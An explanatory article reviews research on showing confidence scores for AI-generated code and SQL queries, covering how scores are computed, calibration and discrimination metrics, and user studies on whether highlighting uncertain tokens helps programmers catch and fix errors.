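# Does showing model confidence help people catch errors in generated code and database queries?

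## What does it mean for a code or query assistant to show its confidence?

A code assistant uses a language model to turn a plain-language request or a half-finished file into code. A text-to-SQL assistant turns a question such as "which customers spent more than 100 euros in May?" into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and often shows the query's results as well. Both kinds of assistant make mistakes, and wrong code usually looks a lot like right code. For example, a query with a faulty condition still runs and returns results that look normal.

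One proposed remedy is to show, next to the output, a measure of how likely it is to be right. Checking takes a lot of time. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on working with coding agents, cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of session time. If a display could point people to the doubtful output, they could check that carefully and skim the rest. For this to work, the confidence figure has to track errors, and people who see it have to catch more errors than they would without it.

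### One token at a time

A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model uses the request, the surrounding code and the tokens it has already produced to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) calls the probability that the model gave a token at that step the token's generation probability. The model computes this number anyway, so displaying it takes little extra work, and the early proposals for showing uncertainty in code all used it.

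The trouble is that a generation probability describes what text is likely to come next. Whether the program works is a different matter. Take this short Python function:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    """Add up the whole numbers from 1 to n."""
    running = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        running += i
    return running
```

A display that marks improbable tokens could mark the harmless name `running` and miss the bug on the next line. The model might give `running` a probability of 0.08 because `total`, `result`, `s` and `acc` would all work equally well. The bug is in `range(1, n)`, which stops at n − 1 in Python, so `sum_to(3)` returns 3 instead of 6. The line needed `n + 1`, but `range(1, n)` is so common in Python that the closing bracket after `n` might well get 0.93. These probabilities are invented to illustrate a real pattern.

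Vasconcelos and colleagues show a real case of this from Codex, an OpenAI model they used in 2022. The low-probability mark fell on the function's name, but the error was a "1" that should have been "-1". Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, make the same point about completions in programmers' editors, noting that a low probability may only mean that several continuations are valid. High probabilities can mislead too. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, give an example of a line with a known bug that GPT-3.5 wrote with an average token probability of 91%.

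### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a single number meant to indicate how likely a whole piece of code, query or answer is to be correct. The most direct way to get one is to combine the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated, and the choice of how to combine them matters a surprising amount.

The same line of code from the same model could be labeled 90% or 9% confident, depending on how the assistant combines the token probabilities. Suppose a line has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.10. The average is 0.90, the minimum is 0.10, and the product, which is the probability of the whole line, is 0.09. Products shrink as answers get longer, so Koohestani and colleagues use the geometric mean (here the tenth root of the product), which is 0.79.

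*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues against averaging confidence over all the tokens in a program. One wrong operator can break the program, and an average over hundreds of tokens obscures the few that decide whether it runs correctly. The paper instead uses entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the candidate tokens at each position, and averages only the five highest values. This seems sensible, but one of those five positions may be where the model had to invent a variable name, a choice that can have high entropy without affecting whether the code is correct.

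Another approach bases the score on agreement between answers rather than on the probabilities. The assistant answers the same request several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the score is high if the answers match. Two very different programs can do the same thing, so *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether two pieces of code would give the same output for every valid input. It compares an original answer with ten more samples. Suppose seven of the ten do the same thing as the original, two do something else, and one does something different from all the others. The simplest score is the share that agrees with the original, 0.70. A score based on entropy over the three groups is 0.68, and one based on the number of groups is 0.80.

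Agreement between answers avoids the variable-name problem, since renaming `running` doesn't change what the program does. But if a model misreads "spent more than 100 euros in May" the same way eleven times, its answers will agree perfectly and all be wrong. *Code Is More Than Text* partly addresses this by also having the model write ten test cases, running the program on them, and scoring it by the share it passes. Those tests can repeat the misreading because they come from the same model.

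A third option is to ask the model how confident it is that the code is correct. Spiess and colleagues give the finished code back to the model and ask for a number. Bouchard and colleagues offer it a six-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a variant that both teams test, the model judges whether the code is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". These questions are about correctness rather than likely wording, but the answer is still text generated by the same model that made any mistakes in the code.

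Finally, researchers can train a separate predictor on cases where the outcome is known. The edit model of Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts which tokens a programmer will change or delete. They built a small version from records of programmers correcting the same completions that their experiment later used. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trains small classifiers on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its probabilities, using test results to label which programs were right. A trained predictor can in principle detect signs of error that the probabilities don't show, but it needs labelled errors to learn from, and what it learns from one kind of code may not apply to another.

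### Score, highlight, abstention

An assistant can use a confidence figure in three main ways. The first is to show a score for the whole output, as a percentage or a colour. Cognition's coding agent Devin displays a rating from green to red at the start of a session, after it has made a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. A single score is compact but doesn't show where an error might be. Klassert objects that a warning about the whole answer still leaves the developer to check all of it.

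Highlights give a location by marking the tokens or lines whose figure falls on the wrong side of a threshold, much as a spell checker underlines a word. OpenAI's online playground had an option to colour individual tokens by generation probability, and an earlier prototype that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe drew a wavy line under doubtful code. A highlight cannot mark code that is absent, so in the `sum_to` example, where the error is a missing `+ 1`, it can at best mark the neighbouring code.

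Abstention means declining to answer, or withholding an answer, because confidence is too low. The person sees a message, or perhaps a question, instead of a query. Devin does something related when its rating is not green. It asks for clarification, and the answers can raise the rating. Abstention keeps wrong answers from reaching people, but it also withholds any right answers that fall below the threshold.

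The threshold deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the same confidence scores can produce two marks on a page of code at one threshold and sixty at another. When a study of highlighting or abstention finds no benefit, the problem may be the scores, the threshold or the whole idea, and one experiment is rarely enough to tell which.

### A perfectly calibrated label that finds nothing

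A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time. People who build confidence scores usually want them to be calibrated, which is a reasonable goal but not enough.

If an assistant labels each of 100 code completions "80%" and 80 of them are right, the labels are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a reviewer find the 20 errors because every completion has the same label. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists this among the "degenerate" cases of calibration. Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, doesn't detect the problem. It sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of outputs that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. In this example, all 100 completions fall into one bin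 with no gap, so expected calibration error is zero.

The labels lack discrimination, which is how well a score ranks right outputs above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant label gets 0.5, the same as random scores would on average.

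If the 80 correct completions were instead labelled "99%" and the 20 wrong ones "95%", discrimination would be perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0. But calibration would be very poor for the wrong completions, since none of the outputs labelled 95% would be correct. A reviewer who knew to check everything below 97% would find every error, but one who took "95%" at face value would probably accept all 20.

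The Brier score, another common measure, combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The constant label scores 0.16 on these completions, and Spiess and colleagues use this kind of constant guess as their "unskilled" baseline. The 99/95 labels do worse, at 0.18, even though they single out every error. A good Brier score or a low calibration error is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a display of those confidence scores could help anyone find a bug.

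The standard way to repair a badly calibrated score is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed outcomes and then shows the value on the curve. As long as the curve rises, this makes the percentages more accurate without changing how the outputs are ranked. That helps when a display prints a percentage, because people will take the number literally. Highlights and abstention depend mostly on the ranking, and engineers can get the same marks from the raw scores by moving the threshold. Calibration and ranking both have to be measured for real scores, and no score in use comes close to the tidy 99/95 case.

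### What people catch

Suppose a person reviews the same 100 completions and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she identifies as wrong, is 75%. Her false alarm rate, the share of right outputs that she rejects, is 10%. Both rates are needed because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. This framework from psychology separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. A display that only makes people more inclined to reject outputs raises both rates, while a useful one raises the catch rate and leaves the false alarm rate roughly unchanged.

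The five wrong completions she accepted are cases of overreliance, which means accepting wrong output. Some overreliance would happen even without a confidence display, because bugs are hard to see. Automation bias is a narrower term for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of doing one's own checking, and it produces two different errors.

In one case, a wrong query arrives with "95%" beside it. She would normally have read the date condition, but the number reassures her and she accepts the query. Researchers call following a wrong signal like this a commission error. In the other, the assistant highlights `running` in the `sum_to` function. She inspects the name, finds it harmless, and moves on past the unmarked `range(1, n)`. This is an omission error, because she has taken the absence of a mark to mean that the line is fine. An experiment that measures only responses to marked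 code will miss it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that both errors also occur with older automated systems in settings such as aviation.

Medicine offers a good model for measuring the effects of correct and incorrect warnings. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs in nine simulated cases, each containing one prescribing error. In some cases the software gave correct alerts, in some it gave none, and in some it missed the error and warned against a safe drug instead. Students missed the error in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with incorrect ones. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of cases when the software warned against it, compared with 7% without alerts. These mistakes occurred even though the instructions said that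 alerts were occasionally wrong and students had a reliable drug reference at hand.

The study's design transfers to programming, but its percentages do not, because a drug alert is much blunter than a shaded token. The design compares good help, bad help and no help on the same kind of task, and it counts errors. Without the "no help" condition, a study can show that one display works better than another, but not whether both are worse than having no display.

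Asking people whether they liked a confidence display, or whether they trusted the assistant more, is easier than counting errors, but the answers are a poor substitute. *Waypoint* cites an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant introduced more security vulnerabilities and rated their code as more secure. It cites another in which experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had sped them up. Higher trust is useful only when the outputs people trust are correct. Raising trust in right and wrong outputs alike is likely to lead to overreliance, which a satisfaction survey would record as a success.

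Figures from products need the same care. Cognition reports that work rated green is twice as likely to lead to a merged change (one that the team accepts into its code) as work rated red. If merging is a fair proxy for being right, that is some evidence of discrimination. It does not show that seeing the colour helped reviewers catch more errors.

### From single completions to long changes

Much of this vocabulary comes from settings where one person decides whether to keep one completion. In 2026 the reviewer often faces a long change written by an agent that has edited many files and run commands along the way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what practitioners write about code review, quotes one who calls reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable". Such review is hard partly because no human author formed the intent behind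 the code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct that intent before checking the code against it.

A single confidence score suits coding agents poorly. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) notes that uncertainty compounds over an agent's successive decisions, and that a score at the end cannot show where the run went wrong. Researchers can also collect estimates along the way, as in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), where agents estimate their probability of success before, during and after a coding task. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds little work dedicated to code agents relative to how widely people use them. For now, a reviewer who sees "90%" above a 5,000-line change must still decide whether to read all of it or skip it.

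## How well do confidence scores track errors in code and SQL?

A confidence display can help people find errors only if wrong programs tend to score lower than right ones. Researchers can test this without showing anyone a display, by generating code, checking which outputs are right, and comparing the scores of right and wrong outputs. The probabilities that a model gives its own tokens are a weak guide to whether code is right. Scores that use more than those probabilities usually do better, as do some scores designed for SQL, but all of them still miss many errors or flag a lot of good code.

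### Reading the numbers

Most of the studies report expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, where zero is perfect. Many also report AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The Brier skill score compares a confidence score with the laziest possible forecast, which gives every output the same number, namely the overall share that is right:

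Brier skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of the lazy forecast)

If a share *p* of the outputs is right, a forecast that always gives this average success rate has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means the confidence score is no more accurate than that forecast, and a negative value means it is less accurate. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) mention that forecasters in other fields conventionally consider a skill of 0.05 desirable.

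Skill is easiest to interpret after rescaling. The 99/95 labels from the earlier example rank perfectly but have a skill of about −0.13, which Platt scaling would raise close to 1. If skill stays near zero after rescaling, the problem is that the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, rather than that the percentages are badly scaled.

### What programmers accept

The largest measurement comes from JetBrains, which makes code editors. Koohestani and colleagues analysed logs from January to June 2025, covering 24.8 million completions in Java, Python and Kotlin on about 760,000 devices. Mellum-4b, a small JetBrains model, generated the completions, and programmers accepted 26% of them.

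The raw score, a geometric mean of token probabilities, was badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.301. Platt scaling cut this to 0.092 but raised the skill score only to −0.015, from −0.558. The rescaled score was therefore still slightly less accurate than showing "26%" beside every completion.

Using separate curves for each language gave no consistent improvement. Curves that kept adapting to each programmer helped slightly, with an average skill of 0.020 and a calibration error of 0.066. Skill varied widely between programmers (standard deviation 0.107), so a constant forecast was probably still better for many of them. Adapting the curves to each project as well brought no further gain, and skill fell to −0.040 where a programmer had little history on a project.

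These figures measure whether programmers accepted the code, not whether it was correct. Programmers reject correct code when they had something else in mind, and they accept wrong code when they plan to fix it or haven't noticed the bug. If a programmer accepts a high-scoring completion without noticing its bug, that acceptance counts in the score's favour.

The way the team fitted the general curve may also explain some of the poor result. About 20,000 times, they hid a few lines of existing code, had the model fill them in, and graded the completion by its similarity to the original. They then applied the curve to a different outcome, acceptance. Still, the per-programmer curves were fitted to acceptances and did only slightly better.

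### What passes the tests

Spiess and colleagues used a stricter outcome, whether the code passed its tests. Koohestani and colleagues note that earlier skill scores for passing tests were higher than their own scores for acceptance. The models and tasks also differed between these studies, so the change of outcome may not explain the whole gap. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* that rescaling worked for most of the tasks Spiess and colleagues tried but failed for program repair, where the model has to fix existing code.

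Newer results are less encouraging, even when tests determine whether the code is correct. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 scores computed from the generated code and six computed from the prompt alone, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of short Python problems. Even the best of the 17 scores for each combination of model and problem set reached an AUROC of only 0.598 to 0.696. The best score also differed between combinations, so a team that picked a score for one model would have little reason to expect it to work on another.

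Rescaling did not make these scores useful either. On BigCodeBench, a set of harder tasks that call real software libraries, it cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average token probability from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill was only 0.001. CodeLlama passed only 6.5% of the tasks, so a display that always showed "6.5%" would have done about as well. Across all the models and tasks, the highest skill after rescaling was 0.041.

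### Confidently wrong code

In these experiments, models mostly assigned high probability to their code even when it contained a bug. On MBPP+, a set of beginner programming problems, failing programs had an average token probability of at least 0.88 with every model. Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program, in case the low confidence was concentrated there, but the scores of passing and failing programs still overlapped greatly.

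On BigCodeBench, two of the models had higher average confidence in programs that failed than in programs that passed. CodeLlama's failing programs averaged 0.956 and its passing ones 0.943, and Qwen2.5-Coder showed the same pattern. For each model, none of the 114 programs with the highest confidence (the top 10%) worked. A random selection of 114 would have included about seven working programs from CodeLlama and nine from Qwen2.5-Coder.

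Both models failed more than 90% of these tasks, so the reversal may occur only when tasks are far too hard for the model. On the easier MBPP+ problems, the same filter raised CodeLlama's pass rate from 46% to 66%. But OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models on those problems, had a pass rate of 71% with or without the filter.

Training a model to follow instructions can raise its confidence scores on programs that fail. It raised the average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, while AUROC stayed near 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence scores on failing programs also rose, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. A model update can therefore change both the size of the scores and how well they separate working programs from failing ones, so a team would have to measure again after each update.

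### Running the code instead

Running a program also provides evidence that token probabilities don't contain. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) sample 100 programs for the same request and run them all on up to 20 inputs. Some inputs are edge cases such as zero or an empty list, and a language model writes the more typical ones. The method compares the programs only with each other, so it doesn't require the correct outputs. For each pair of programs, it computes the share of inputs on which the two behave identically. It then combines these shares into an entropy score, which is 0 if every program behaves the same way and 1 if they all behave differently.

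In tests of eight models on four sets of coding tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, compared with 0.33 to 0.62 for a score based on average token probabilities. For example, with GPT-4.1-mini on basic Python problems, it was 0.90, compared with 0.60. This is the strongest evidence so far that a confidence score can usefully track errors in code.

I would be misleading to take those figures as the accuracy of a label on a single program, though.

 

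Ren and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the 100 programs passed the tests. Their AUROC therefore measures how well confidence predicts whether the model can solve a task, while a programmer wants to know whether the one program on the screen is right. The method also takes much longer than reading the model's probabilities. In a test of smaller samples, AUROC was 0.635 with five programs, 0.765 with 25 and 0.782 with 100, and going from five to 100 took about seven times as long.

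Running the programs doesn't help when they all share a misreading, as in one task. The request was for the even digits between two numbers, so the answer can only contain 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. DeepSeek-Coder consistently wrote programs that return even *integers*, including 10 and 12. The disagreement score was 0.05, close to the minimum, and the pass rate was zero.

### Which token, which line

Averaging token probabilities is a particular problem when a model edits code, because most of the tokens copy existing code and have probabilities close to 1. Lin and colleagues therefore tried using the lowest token probability in the output as the score. They tested 14 open models on fixing bugs, patching security holes and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment.

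For bug fixes, the lowest probability worked better as a confidence score than the average. After rescaling, the average gave most fixes nearly the same confidence, and all of them fell into at most three bins. The lowest probability spread them over five to nine bins, which gives a reviewer more information for comparing fixes.

The advantage did not hold for revisions that answered a reviewer's comment, where scores averaged over the whole output were at least as good at ranking correct revisions above incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the freedom that such comments leave. A low probability may only mean that the model had a choice, as with the variable name `running`. For security patches, no score predicted well whether the patch would pass an automated check.

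To evaluate confidence scores for single lines or tokens, researchers need to know which tokens are wrong, and a failed test doesn't show that. Gros and Devanbu used repairs to label the wrong tokens. They gave 1,775 programming problems to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and ran tests on the resulting programs. Two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then tried to fix each failing program with as few changes as possible. These models could see details of the failed tests and a reference solution if one existed. Gros and Devanbu kept the smallest change that passed every test. If neither model could fix a program, they compared it with the reference solution.

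Every token that the repair changes or removes counts as wrong, and so does the token right after an insertion. In `sum_to`, where the repair inserts `+ 1` after `n`, the closing bracket would count as wrong. A line counts as right only if all its tokens do.

The team then compared several ways of scoring each line. Token probability used the lowest value in the line. For agreement, the model wrote five more programs, and a token's score was the share of them in which it survived. The model also rated its own lines from 0 to 1. Finally, the team trained a predictor on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it read the code. The results for lines, with skill measured after rescaling, were:

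| Score for each line | GPT-4o: skill | GPT-4o: AUROC | Qwen2.5-Coder: skill | Qwen2.5-Coder: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Model's own rating | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Trained predictor | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Token probability again did worst. Its calibration error after rescaling was only 0.01, but that is because nearly all the rescaled scores were close to the average. The trained predictor did best, without needing access to GPT-4o's internals. Even one that used a half-billion-parameter model reached a skill of 0.19 on GPT-4o's code.

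That lead shrank when the researchers trained the predictor on three of their four problem sets and tested it on the fourth, an unfamiliar kind of code. On functions from popular GitHub projects, the most realistic of the four sets, the predictor's best skill score for GPT-4o's lines was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for agreement between samples. GPT-4o's own ratings had an excellent AUROC of 0.94 on one set of short problems, but only 0.63 on the GitHub functions. For the trained predictor to work, a team would probably first have to collect and repair failures from its own code.

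The labels also have limits. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems, the repairs changed an average of 46% of the tokens in GPT-4o's programs, so the labels do little to locate the bug. The team dropped 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failures on that set because neither repair model could fix them, so the results leave out many of the worst programs.

Spotting a bad program is also different from finding the bad line in it. A predictor can do fairly well in the table by giving low scores to every line of a hard problem. Klassert tested the two abilities separately. His predictors reached an AUROC of 0.90 for whole answers in the best case, but predicting wrong lines across a mix of right and wrong programs was much harder. When the predictor only had to rank the lines of programs that had failed, the faulty line was among its top three 81% of the time in the best setting. He suggests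 scoring the whole program first and highlighting lines only where that score is low. The highlights would then depend on the first score being right.

### Wrong queries and unanswerable questions

SQL makes it easier to refine a confidence score, because much of the variation in a query is harmless and easy to recognise. For example, `SELECT` and `select` are equivalent, as are `!=` and `<>`. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026) use this to adjust the token probabilities. Their score leaves out tokens that can't affect the result, such as extra spaces and optional keywords, and adds together the probabilities of equivalent spellings. It then combines the remaining probabilities, which are mostly for table names, column names, values and conditions.

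The tests used Spider and BIRD, two standard collections of questions about databases, of which BIRD is the harder. For GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, the cleaned-up average had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for a plain average over all tokens. Running several queries and checking whether they returned the same rows gave 0.76. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave 0.58, with a calibration error of 0.52. The model's own rating is therefore one of the weakest scores in the comparison, although it is also one of the easiest to build into an assistant.

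Averaging the probabilities worked better on BIRD, where queries are long, and multiplying them worked better on Spider, where queries are short. The best AUROC for GPT-4o-mini on Spider was 0.80.

The database can answer every question in these two collections, so the results are only about wrong queries. Real users also ask questions the database can't answer, such as one about customers' ages when no table records them. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested both kinds of failure. For most of their models, the score was the highest entropy at any token, on the reasoning that one wrong part can make the whole query wrong. A simple classifier then used the score to reject queries. It detected unanswerable questions more easily than wrong queries.

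The classifier caught most of the errors, but it also rejected good queries, in some tests more than half of them. With T5-3B, an older model that the team trained for the task, it caught 92% of the errors on a set of hospital questions that included unanswerable ones, and the share of questions with a correct answer fell from 71% to 63%. On answerable questions about unfamiliar databases, it caught 82% of the errors, but the share with a correct answer fell from 71% to 27%. With GPT-4, it caught 98%, and the share fell from 77% to 19%. The paper defines its rate of wrongly rejected queries in two ways, and these figures follow the arithmetic in its results. The comparisons are rough because the two sets differ in more than their unanswerable questions, and because GPT-4 needed a different score, as the team could not get its full probabilities.

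These losses conflict less with an AUROC of 0.83 than they may seem to. If the scores of right and wrong queries follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the wrong queries at that AUROC means rejecting nearly half of the right ones. So confidence scores can detect both wrong SQL and unanswerable questions, but a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all the wrong SQL would make an assistant very frustrating to use.

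### Stronger models, rarer errors

The newest closed models in these measurements are GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small, fast models well behind what programmers can use in late 2026. The results may not carry over to stronger models. Some of the methods are also hard for outsiders to repeat, because companies typically keep the hidden states of their best models private, and often the token probabilities too. Ren and colleagues give GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples of such models. Outsiders can still compare several answers from a closed model or have a small open model read its code.

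Better models also make fewer errors, so each warning is less likely to be justified even if the score is as good as before. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a score with an AUROC of 0.83 can flag 75% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 225 wrong ones and 175 right ones, so more than half of the warnings are justified. If only 40 are wrong, it flags 30 wrong ones and 240 right ones, so nearly nine out of ten warnings are false alarms.

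## Does highlighting uncertain tokens help programmers fix generated code?

Highlights probably help programmers fix generated code if they mark tokens that need changing. Highlights based on generation probability mostly mark other tokens, and they did not help in the main experiment on this question, by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Highlights from an edit model seemed to help, but that result is hard to apply to a product because producing the highlights required other programmers to correct the same code first.

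### First reactions to marked code

The idea came from interviews reported in *Perfection Not Required?* (2021). Weisz, Muller and colleagues showed 11 software engineers a Java function and its Python translation by TransCoder, a model that translates code between programming languages. The engineers first saw the plain translation, then a version with low-confidence tokens in red, then one with alternative translations in pop-up menus. The translation contained a real logic error in a loop.

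Several engineers liked the red marks. One said that something to draw his attention to likely errors would be "super helpful", and another thought of the marks as a checklist. But the marks also confused people. They fell on comments, an opening bracket and a quotation mark, and one engineer couldn't see why the tool had marked a line as uncertain when he would have written it with complete confidence. Two engineers did find the loop error, but by comparing the alternative translations. Everyone saw the alternatives last, so by then they had also had the most time to study the code.

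A year later, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, showed a similar idea to 43 software engineers in nine online workshops. Their mock-up marked a doubtful line of generated code with a wavy underline. The engineers thought this would guide their attention to weak code, but they also wanted to know why the model was uncertain and what else it might have written. Some wanted red, yellow and green levels to show what to fix first, and others wanted to run the doubtful part on its own to see what it did.

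Both studies collected opinions about prototypes, and neither measured whether anyone fixed more errors. The complaints about brackets and comments suggested that highlights could fail if programmers kept inspecting marked tokens and finding nothing wrong.

### Thirty programmers, three faulty programs

Vasconcelos and colleagues first presented their experiment at a workshop in 2022. They posted a longer preprint in 2023 and published the final version in the journal *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

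The participants were 30 employees of one large US technology company, all with some Python experience. Half had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI code completion tool. Each person had up to ten minutes for each of three short exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They started each exercise with a completion that Codex had written in June 2022 and that contained errors. They could run the code whenever they liked, and could also run unit tests, which are small automatic checks that compare a program's output with the right answer.

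Each participant did one exercise with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens with low generation probability, and one with highlights from the edit model. The researchers randomised the order of the exercises and the display used for each.

To build the edit model, the researchers had asked nine other employees to correct the completions, with six assigned to each. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The display highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three exercises. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose a generation probability threshold that highlighted about the same amount of text. Highlighting every token below 0.694 gave 205 characters.

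That threshold is generous, since it marks tokens that the model gave a probability of up to 69%. The two displays also looked quite different, even with the same number of highlighted characters. The edit model's highlights were mostly in one exercise, where they covered a whole block of unnecessary code, while the low-probability highlights were scattered across all three exercises. One participant remembered a highlight on every second or third line and said he had ignored them all. A stricter threshold would have been less distracting, but it could not have highlighted any errors that this one missed, because lowering the threshold only removes highlights.

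### One zero too many

The exercise called Base 7 shows how the two methods differ. The task is to write a number in base 7, where the digits count ones, sevens, forty-nines and so on, so that 8 becomes "11". Codex's program put an extra 0 in the output. The function below is a simplified illustration of that kind of bug, for whole numbers from zero up:

```python
def to_base_7(num):
    if num == 0:
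        return "0"
    return to_base_7(num // 7) + str(num % 7)
```

The last line works out the final digit (`num % 7` is the remainder after dividing by 7) and calls the function again to get the digits before it. When nothing is left to convert, the function adds a "0" at the front, so 8 comes out as "011". Deleting the 0 between the quotation marks fixes this, but the function then returns an empty string for zero instead of "0".

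Similarly, in the real exercise, deleting one 0 was enough to pass all the unit tests, but the program still failed on an edge case they didn't cover.

The edit model highlighted only that 0. The low-probability highlights fell on `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, which were all correct, so they don't help a programmer who is looking for a bug. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that low-probability tokens often come where the code defines a class, begins a loop or returns a value.

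In the Ugly Number problem, which is to check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5, Codex wrote code that looks like Ruby instead of Python. It closed blocks with `end`, which Python doesn't use, and wrote `true` and `false` without the capitals Python requires. The edit model highlighted these errors, but the low-probability display missed them. This makes sense because `end` is a likely token once a program has started in Ruby.

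The low-probability highlights did better on Most Common Word, the third exercise, where they marked one of the two errors, but they also marked a comment and some correct code. The edit model highlighted both errors and nothing else.

### Faster, but was the code better?

The averages for the three displays were:

| Measure | No highlights | Low generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
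| Time in minutes (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The edit model did best on every row, but few of the differences are statistically reliable. Participants were clearly faster with the edit model than with low-probability highlights (p = 0.003). For a team deciding whether to add highlights, the comparison that matters is with no highlights, and there the gain in speed was only marginal (p = 0.066). The reliable gain over no highlights was that participants added about 38% fewer characters (p = 0.010). That is a benefit only if their final code was at least as good.

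The study can't establish whether the edit model's highlights helped. The differences in unit tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145), so gaps this large would turn up about 15% of the time even if highlights had no effect. With only 30 attempts per display, the 12-point gap between the edit model and plain code has a margin of error of up to 25 points either way, by a rough calculation. The edit model could have helped a lot or not at all. However, it came first in all three exercises, and the low-probability display came last each time.

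The accuracy figures also measure judgment less well than they seem to. In Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished before the time limit passed every test, whichever display they had, so the share of tests passed in those two exercises was mostly another measure of speed. The researchers expect the time gap would have been wider without the limit, which seems right, but the accuracy gap might well have narrowed because slower participants would have had time to get their programs working.

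Participants slightly favoured the edit model's tool. Thirteen ranked it first, while nine preferred the tool without highlights and eight the one with low-probability highlights. But the rankings also reflect the code that participants were given. One participant put the edit model's tool last and the low-probability tool first "because it gave me Python code that worked". All the tools used the same completions, so his ranking reflected differences between the exercises.

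### The same tokens, with and without highlights

In the study's most informative result, programmers kept unchanged only 35.3% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, compared with 87.1% of the tokens without highlights. The highlights can't explain the whole gap, because the edit model picks out tokens that programmers tend to change anyway.

To separate the two effects, Vasconcelos and colleagues checked the same tokens among participants who saw the code without highlights. These participants left 53.5% of the tokens unedited, compared with 35.3% when the tokens were highlighted. Only the highlighting differed, so this gap is an estimate of its effect.

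For tokens with low generation probability, the same comparison gave 76.8% without highlights and 73.9% with them, so colour alone barely changed what people edited. Participants seem to have looked at the highlighted `return`, seen nothing wrong and left it alone, or stopped looking at the highlights. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison as a hypothesis, but the contrast between 18 points and 3 points fits all their other findings.

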